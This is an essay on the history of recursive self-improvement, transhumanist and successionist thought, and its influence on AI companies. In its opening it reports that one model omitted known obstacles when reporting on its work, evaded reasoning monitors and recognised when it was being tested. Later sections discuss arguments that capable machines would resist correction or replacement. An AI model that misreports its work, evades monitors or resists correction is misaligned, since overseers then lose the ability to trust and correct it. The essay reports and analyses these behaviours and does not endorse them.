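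The extracts also contain warnings about the model's honesty. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. These findings matter for safety, and also for the measurements, because a busy researcher may count a job as a success if the agent doesn't mention that part of it failed.

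Outside tests of self-improvement have found smaller effects. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, tested six AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The AI models started from an already very fast version, with up to $10,000 each, and made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*. The contest may understate their ability because the easy improvements had already been made, but an intelligence explosion would also have to continue past that point.

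In another experiment, a model with 27 billion adjustable numbers edited some of them itself. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the model's best edit raised its score on mathematics problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. Each session started again from the original model, so no improved version tried to improve itself further, and Good's argument needs a series of such steps. Wen's survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), concludes that some systems have got better at producing later improvements in limited settings, but that nobody has shown reliable acceleration.

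### Does the feedback sustain itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines the conditions for what it calls a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without any more researchers or computers. This may not happen if ideas become harder to find, the weak point in Good's argument, or if something other than intelligence is scarce.

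Their test multiplies three numbers:

1. How much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they take this as 1.
2. How much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. They take this as about 6.5, using a capability index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests.

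If the product is greater than 1, each round of improvement more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the next. If it is less than 1, progress from this source slows down. The second number has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, for the product to reach 1. Each extra point on the index would therefore have to make research about 15 per cent more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers estimated that a recent model made them four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold of 15 per cent. A gain of 15 per cent a point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and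 a doubling over 16 points would be only about 4 per cent a point.

The result is sensitive to the first number, though. The economists use an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, but they also cite a newer estimate of tenfold. With the newer estimate, if research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort has probably grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also expect the return from each point to rise as AI becomes more useful in research. The figures are therefore better evidence that the acceleration had not begun by mid-2026 than that it will not begin soon.

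Even a real acceleration might stop. Suppose training a model involves two 50-hour jobs, and AI makes one almost instantaneous. Training now takes about 50 hours instead of 100, and speeding up that job further would save almost no time. Experiments also need computers, and a smarter researcher may have to wait just as long to use them.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish between narrow and broad capabilities. AI might improve very quickly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but slowly at work whose results are harder to judge. Narrow capabilities could speed up AI research for a time, but they would not amount to an ultraintelligent machine in Good's sense.

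### Machines in humanity's place

Vinge came closest to giving a date for the replacement of humans, since he expected the human era to end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived. That prediction cannot be tested until such an intelligence exists. Machines' success at particular tasks is weak evidence for it, since chess programs have beaten every human champion for years and people still run the game's federations.

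Evidence that machines improve machines is more relevant, because Butler and Moravec both thought succession would depend on machines that could maintain and reproduce themselves. But writing better software is only part of maintaining and reproducing a machine. People still mine copper, build chip factories and repair power lines, and they can refuse. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

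The evidence is better for the dependence that Butler expected to come first. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30 per cent of their team's computing power and 40 per cent of its people.

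## From transhumanist circles to AI laboratories

Several people who founded or financed today's AI companies had read transhumanist writers or met them, and some have said that this contact influenced them. Documented contact is better evidence of influence than a resemblance between ideas, because people often think of the same thing independently. Harris (2022) found in *The History of AI Rights Research* that academics writing about rights for machines often seemed unaware of others working on the same questions. But contact does not prove influence, since a founder may read a book, agree with it and start a company for some other reason.

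### The Extropian list

In the early 1990s Max More's Extropians started an email list. Its members, who included Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg, argued about uploading, freezing the dead, digital money and how soon machines would overtake people. Moravec's essay *The Age of Robots* appeared in the proceedings of the first Extropian conference in 1994.

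Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) joined the list as a teenager after dropping out of school. According to Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?*, he had found like-minded people but thought they lacked ambition. In "Staring into the Singularity" (1996), he wrote that he had had enough of "crack houses, dictatorships, torture chambers, disease, old age" and much else, and wanted superhuman intelligence to end them as soon as possible.

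His argument for expecting it soon began with computer speed, which was doubling about every two years. If machines as intelligent as people took over the research, each doubling would take half as long as the one before, and the whole series would end within four years. Like Good, he assumed without proof that the problems would not get harder too quickly. He also assumed that factories and experiments would speed up along with the thinking.

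### Yudkowsky changes his mind

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with money from supporters Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its original purpose was to speed up the development of AI. In a series of blog posts from 2008, he recalled that he had seen no danger in this because he thought that if anything was truly worth doing, a mind far more intelligent than ours would discover it and do it, and if nothing was, there was nothing to lose.

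By 2001, when he published the book-length "Creating Friendly AI", Yudkowsky thought that the designers would have to make the machine benevolent. He wanted it to treat its current goals as imperfect guesses at what its programmers had meant, rather than follow fixed rules, so that it would have a reason to accept corrections. This addressed the problem in Wiener's example of the bottle factory, because a machine that doubted its instructions might ask whether the owner really wanted so many bottles. But the machine would still need a good idea of what its programmers meant. Yudkowsky later regarded the design as obsolete.

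Eliezer Yudkowsky became steadily more alarmed about AI. In 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful systems, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He still hoped for a posthuman future, but he thought nobody knew how to build a machine that would bring it about.

The argument that changed his mind goes roughly as follows:

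1. An intelligent machine predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses the ones that best serve its goals.
2. Better predictions show it how to reach a goal but do not tell it which goal to have.
3. Making the machine more intelligent therefore does not by itself make its goals any better.
4. Most goals are easier to achieve with more energy and materials, and harder to achieve if somebody switches the machine off.
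5. A very capable machine whose goals leave out human welfare would therefore have reasons to take what people need and to resist correction.

Bostrom later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. Some philosophers reject the thesis because they think that anyone who fully understood what is right would want to do it. Clever fraudsters are evidence against this view, since they may understand perfectly well that they are doing wrong. But humans have desires that compete with their conscience, so the example does not settle what a perfectly rational mind would do.

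A more practical objection is that the orthogonality thesis concerns only which minds are possible. Engineers train language models on human writing, so the models' goals are probably more human than goals chosen at random. This reduces the danger, though a model can learn what people value without acquiring those values. The thesis also counts against the successionist hope that more intelligent machines will be morally better than people, a view close to the one Yudkowsky held before 2001.

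### Bostrom's wider audience

In 1998, the year he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, Bostrom argued in "How Long Before Superintelligence?" that superhuman AI might arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. He estimated the brain's computing power at between 10¹⁴ operations a second, Moravec's figure, and 10¹⁷, which was based on a count of the brain's connections. The paper was mostly about whether and when superhuman AI was possible.

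Nick Bostrom's "Existential Risks" (2002) defined such risks as those that would wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently ruin its potential. In one of its examples, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a computer to do so, killing the person who asked. The paper appeared in the World Transhumanist Association's journal, which is good evidence that academic study of these risks grew partly out of transhumanism. The political theorist Apolline Taillandier similarly describes the movement's history as a change from hopes of boundless expansion to fears for the survival of intelligent life.

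*Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much larger audience. By then Bostrom directed an institute at Oxford, and readers could accept his warning without knowing or caring about transhumanism. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended the book and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Sam Altman called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject.

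### How the ideas reached the companies

The London company DeepMind, founded in 2010, was one of the first to set out explicitly to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Fortune (2024). AGI means a machine with intellectual abilities as broad as a person's. DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg has said he formed his expectations about AGI around 2001, after reading a book by Ray Kurzweil. The Singularity Institute's Canadian branch later gave him a prize for his research. In 2010 he and his co-founder Demis Hassabis spoke at the Institute's Singularity Summit conference and used the occasion to meet the investor Peter Thiel, a donor to the Institute who became one of DeepMind's first backers.

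Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015. In a private email to Musk in May 2015, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email was later published because of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It shows fear of the technology and rivalry with Google, but no wish to become posthuman.

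In 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was teasing a man who wanted to shut his company down, so he may have exaggerated. But he was in a position to know, and his claim about DeepMind fits the other evidence.

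Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a similar case. He read Yudkowsky's warnings in 2009, gave money to the Singularity Institute, and then invested in DeepMind and later in Anthropic, hoping to make them more careful. The transhumanists' best-documented influence on the industry therefore came through their warnings. People who feared superintelligence helped fund companies that were trying to build it, because they expected somebody to build it anyway.

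The technical methods mostly came from outside transhumanist circles. Researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades before these companies existed. In 2017 a team at Google invented the transformer, the design used in today's language models, and tested it mainly on translation. If the Extropians had never met, engineers would probably have had the same tools at about the same time, but fewer might have worked for companies whose declared goal was AGI.

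### Page, Musk and Altman

At a party in about 2015, Larry Page accused Elon Musk of being a "speciesist". The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, wrote that Page defended digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Musk has said the disagreement was a reason for founding OpenAI, although he has since sued the company and has an interest in how people tell the story.

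Page's words resemble Moravec's. Page could have got the idea from Kurzweil, who knew Moravec's work well and whom Page hired at Google in 2012, but nothing here shows that he did. He might have held it already and hired Kurzweil because they agreed.

Musk's position, or at least his tone, has changed. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped people were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer, loads the main system and hands over control. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces the post with some reactions. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus took it to mean that Musk was ready to replace people with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI also understood Musk to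 mean that people were building a successor species.

That is the natural reading of the metaphor, since nobody needs a boot loader once the system is running. But the post does not say that people should disappear, and a computer's boot loader usually stays on the disk. A one-sentence social media post is good evidence that Musk no longer found the comparison depressing, but poor evidence of what he would do if he had to choose between people and machines.

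Altman used the same metaphor in a 2017 blog post, "The Merge", while he and Musk were both leading OpenAI. He wrote that people could either be the boot loader for digital intelligence and then "fade into an evolutionary tree branch", or work out how to merge with it. He preferred the merger, which he thought might involve electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. A year earlier, he had told *The New Yorker* that he would love to upload his brain, and he later signed up with Nectome, a company that hoped to preserve brains for uploading.

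Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* concludes that Altman favours human extinction, because uploaded people would no longer belong to our species. This follows only if people who change species cease to exist rather than survive in another form, which is again the question of personal identity. The article also attributes to Altman the view that machines and uploaded people will enslave everyone who refuses to merge. He said that without a merger, either "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". He was warning about a conflict and did not say what would happen to individuals who refused.

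On 1 May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* treats this as an attempt to calm people worried about their jobs. Altman may also have changed his mind in the nine years since his earlier statement about merging with machines. The two statements are still compatible, since a person who merges with a machine is also augmented.

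### Effective accelerationism and the successionists

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 as an online movement for developing AI as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted under the name Based Beff Jezos. Sigal Samuel's Vox report *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) quotes him describing e/acc as a "meta-religion" about having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. Verdon also wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

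Several powerful people have shown sympathy for e/acc. The investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc writers and Nick Land among his "patron saints". Garry Tan, the head of the start-up funder Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his online profile and invested in Verdon's company. But Andreessen expects AI to make people richer and healthier. An investor can like the first half of the movement's message, that nobody should slow AI down, without thinking about the second half.

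Samuel also attended one of Daniel Faggella's "Worthy Successor" meetings, in New York in September 2025. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there. When the former congressman Brad Carson said that AI should remain a tool, Faggella told Carson he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he would accept human extinction, because the machines had learned from human writing and something of the human spirit would survive in them. Moravec had made the same argument about cultural inheritance.

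*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) also quotes the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who says he meets many AI workers who believe that a future without people would be better, and that some of them think it wrong to have human babies. *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* (Landymore) repeats the writer David A. Price's name for such people, the "cheerful apocalyptics". These reports show that some people in the industry hold this view, but they cannot show how common it is, because people who go to a meeting about successors are not typical of their companies, and shocking remarks at parties are easier to remember than ordinary ones.

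### Handing over control

By late 2026 people in the industry were also arguing about a less extreme idea, "handoverism". In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that handoverists, unlike successionists, put human interests first but think that well-designed machines in positions of power might serve those interests best. He compares government to refuse collection, and sees no reason for people to keep doing a job that robots do more safely.

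One of his reasons is that would-be dictators now need workers and soldiers, who can refuse to obey. Once machines do that work, a president who controlled them would need nobody's consent, so it might be safer if no human controlled them. This is a serious problem, but the comparison with refuse collection leaves out how hard it would be to remove a machine that held such power. A city can replace a bad collection robot because the robot does not command the police. If people also gave a machine control of the army, they would have to judge it correctly the first time, because it could resist being replaced.

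In November 2026 Axios reported that executives at other AI companies were criticising a supposedly common view inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will absurd, and said that legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes both, and objects that no democratic process had decided to build such systems. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi suspects that the unnamed executives were mostly repeating OpenAI's line, so the accusation may reflect competition as much as Anthropic's beliefs. He also thinks that no company has a workable plan for keeping control of superintelligence, in which case a handover could happen even at a company where nobody believes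 in it.

### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres give the best-known argument that all this belongs to a single tradition. They published it in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024 under the title "The TESCREAL Bundle". The acronym stands for seven movements:

- Transhumanism.
- Extropianism.
- Singularitarianism, the belief that people will soon create superhuman intelligence and should try to bring it about.
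- Cosmism, which looks forward to intelligence spreading through the universe.
- Rationalism, in the sense of the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to think clearly.
- Effective altruism, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible.
- Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page on the website of DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, Gebru and Torres argue that the values that made AGI a dominant goal in AI go back to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. In their account, transhumanists belong to a second wave of eugenics, which would use genetic engineering and other technology to improve people directly instead of controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, a eugenicist who also promoted transhumanism, connects the two waves.

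Gebru and Torres argue that some of the old prejudices survived. They cite messages about race on the Extropian list. In the most notorious of these, from 1996, Bostrom wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023, when the message was about to become public, and said he completely repudiated it.

The paper does not claim that everyone in AI shares these views. Globaia, which has published notes on the paper, explains that it is about the ideologies behind the race to build AGI, and that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies.

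The thesis combines claims that need different evidence. It is well established that the seven movements share members, since Yudkowsky and Bostrom each belonged to several, and it is fairly clear that they share assumptions. The claim that eugenics explains why companies build AGI is much harder to support. Transhumanism took its name and some of its hopes from Huxley, a eugenicist, but that does not show that Hassabis or Altman wanted AGI because of them. A message from 1996 is evidence about its author and about what other members of the mailing list would tolerate, but weak evidence about engineers who joined a company twenty years later.

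Gebru and Torres object to AGI partly because its uses are undefined, according to Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025). An engineer can test a bridge because she knows what loads it must carry, but nobody can list everything that an all-purpose machine will do. This is a reasonable safety worry whatever the founders believed. Companies can and do test for particular dangers, but passing those tests doesn't show that untested uses are safe.

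### Which posthumans?

In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (October 2026) pointed out a distinction that reports on successionists had blurred. Most people in these movements who want posthumans want to become posthuman themselves, through enhancement or uploading, and many strongly object to separate machines that would simply displace people. When *The New York Times* asked Peter Thiel in 2025 whether the human race should endure, he hesitated before saying yes. He then said he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies, but that he would rather keep his body than become a computer program.

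This is how Bernal's way of surpassing humanity differs from Moravec's, and Torres is right that a person who rejects one may accept the other. Torres nevertheless calls both groups "pro-extinctionist". Some transhumanists say ordinary people could live alongside posthumans, but Torres finds this implausible because ordinary people would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources the posthumans wanted.

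This prediction about what posthumans would do may be correct, and Bernal feared something similar. But someone who thinks it is wrong can want to be enhanced without wanting anyone to die out. Torres includes Amodei because Amodei has written that uploads might someday help humanity overcome its physical limits, but Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say that our species should disappear. Most people who support air travel know that some aeroplanes will crash. It is fair to ask what they are doing to prevent crashes, but it would be unfair to say that they support them.

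### The replies

James Hughes, a sociologist who once directed the World Transhumanist Association, and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied in 2023 with the essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They agree with some criticisms of the movements and their wealthy supporters, but argue that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres ignore. They also worry that condemning them all discourages people on the left from thinking about future technology. They made the same case in 2025 on the podcast Bungacast, in the episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?*

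Left-wing transhumanists are good evidence against the claim that the movement is reactionary by nature, but weaker evidence against a claim about the AI industry, where the progressive wing may have had little money or influence. Hughes is also defending a movement he helped to lead. Torres has a personal history with it too, as a former longtermist who, according to Sirius in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, first encountered transhumanism as a critic in the mid-2000s.

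In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while Andreessen thinks delay would cause deaths, yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants can spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most things but would both seem to a medieval peasant to believe in liberal democracy. Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat everyone who accepts one of these ideas as if they accepted all of them. For example, an effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

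*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, turns this method on Gebru and Torres, tracing what they say about millenarian beliefs to religious and political arguments of the early and middle twentieth century. Whether or not that lineage is correct, it shows how easily a writer can find one. Most modern opinions resemble some older, less respectable one, so a resemblance is weak evidence of influence unless letters, citations or memories support it.

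### Money, soldiers and scientists

The race to AGI can also be explained without transhumanism, most obviously by profit. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres accepts that profit drives Microsoft and Google but says that it is only part of the explanation. Profit explains very well why Microsoft put a billion dollars into OpenAI in 2019 and why Meta announced in January 2024 that it was also aiming for general intelligence. It explains less of what happened in 2010, when most investors thought AGI was a fantasy and DeepMind's founders went to a Singularity conference to look for money.

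Military funding matters more for the earlier history. In 1963 the US defence department's research agency gave MIT $2.2 million for a computing project that included Minsky's AI group, and from 1981 the US Navy's research office supported Moravec's robots. The Navy presumably wanted useful machines and was not interested in his view of robots as humanity's descendants. The journalist Chris Hedges, in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, blames "military-contracting capitalists" for the present danger. But Google promised when it bought DeepMind in 2014 not to use its technology for weapons, and OpenAI prohibited military uses until January 2024, so defence contracts are a poor explanation of why those two companies began.

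The historian Jill Lepore, whom Hedges interviews, proposes a different origin, connecting the industry's leaders with science fiction and with the technocracy movement of the 1930s, which wanted engineers to govern. Musk's grandfather Joshua Haldeman was a leader of the movement in Canada, but he died when Musk was two, so Musk could hardly have learned about it from him.

Ordinary scientific ambition is a stronger rival explanation for the pursuit of AGI. The AI researcher Pei Wang writes in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a Temple University page, that the field began in the 1950s with the goal of building a thinking machine and turned to narrower problems in the 1970s and 1980s because the original one was so hard. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that people adopted the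 term "AGI" to get back to that goal. On this account, AI researchers don't need a special ideology to want to build an intelligent machine.

However, the people who revived the goal were often transhumanists too. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term after Legg suggested it to him, was later the Singularity Institute's director of research. The goal came from scientific ambition, but transhumanism may have helped by supplying people who still took it seriously when most of their colleagues had given it up.

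How much a founder's beliefs matter also depends on how much freedom he has. In a podcast summary, Qureshi relays the argument that so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs affect all of civilisation. Butler's account of manufacturers suggests the opposite, because each had to buy the new machine whatever he believed. Founders' beliefs probably mattered most when their companies were small and had few rivals.

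### What the archives could show

Much of the Extropian mailing list survives, and a researcher could compare it with the founders' letters and early business plans. DeepMind's 2010 pitches to investors would be especially useful. If Hassabis and Legg talked about superintelligence to Thiel and about computer games to everyone else, the shared belief probably helped them get his money. If they gave everyone the same plan, Thiel may just have been more willing to take a risk than other investors.

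Notes from before the founders met any transhumanists would show whether they already wanted to build human-level AI. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer, could have formed the ambition on his own. Researchers could also quickly search a company's early messages for Moravec, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but they would then have to read the messages, because people sometimes mention writers to ridicule them. Harris did a similar search of 270 academic publications on rights for machines and found that 71 mentioned Asimov and 19 mentioned *R.U.R.*

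Records of decisions would be better evidence than reading lists, especially where belief and profit conflicted. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid. Some board members had links to effective altruism. Staff and investors forced his return within five days. The outcome suggests that commercial interests were stronger by then. The directors' messages to one another could show whether fear of superintelligence contributed to the dismissal.

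Researchers would also need to look at companies whose founders had no contact with these circles. If such companies adopted the same goal at the same time and took the same risks, then competition or the technology itself would explain most of what happened. If they joined only after DeepMind and OpenAI had shown that the goal could be profitable, the early believers may have caused the race to start earlier. Researchers could not determine from letters how many years earlier, because nobody knows how soon Hassabis would have found another investor if Thiel had turned him down.
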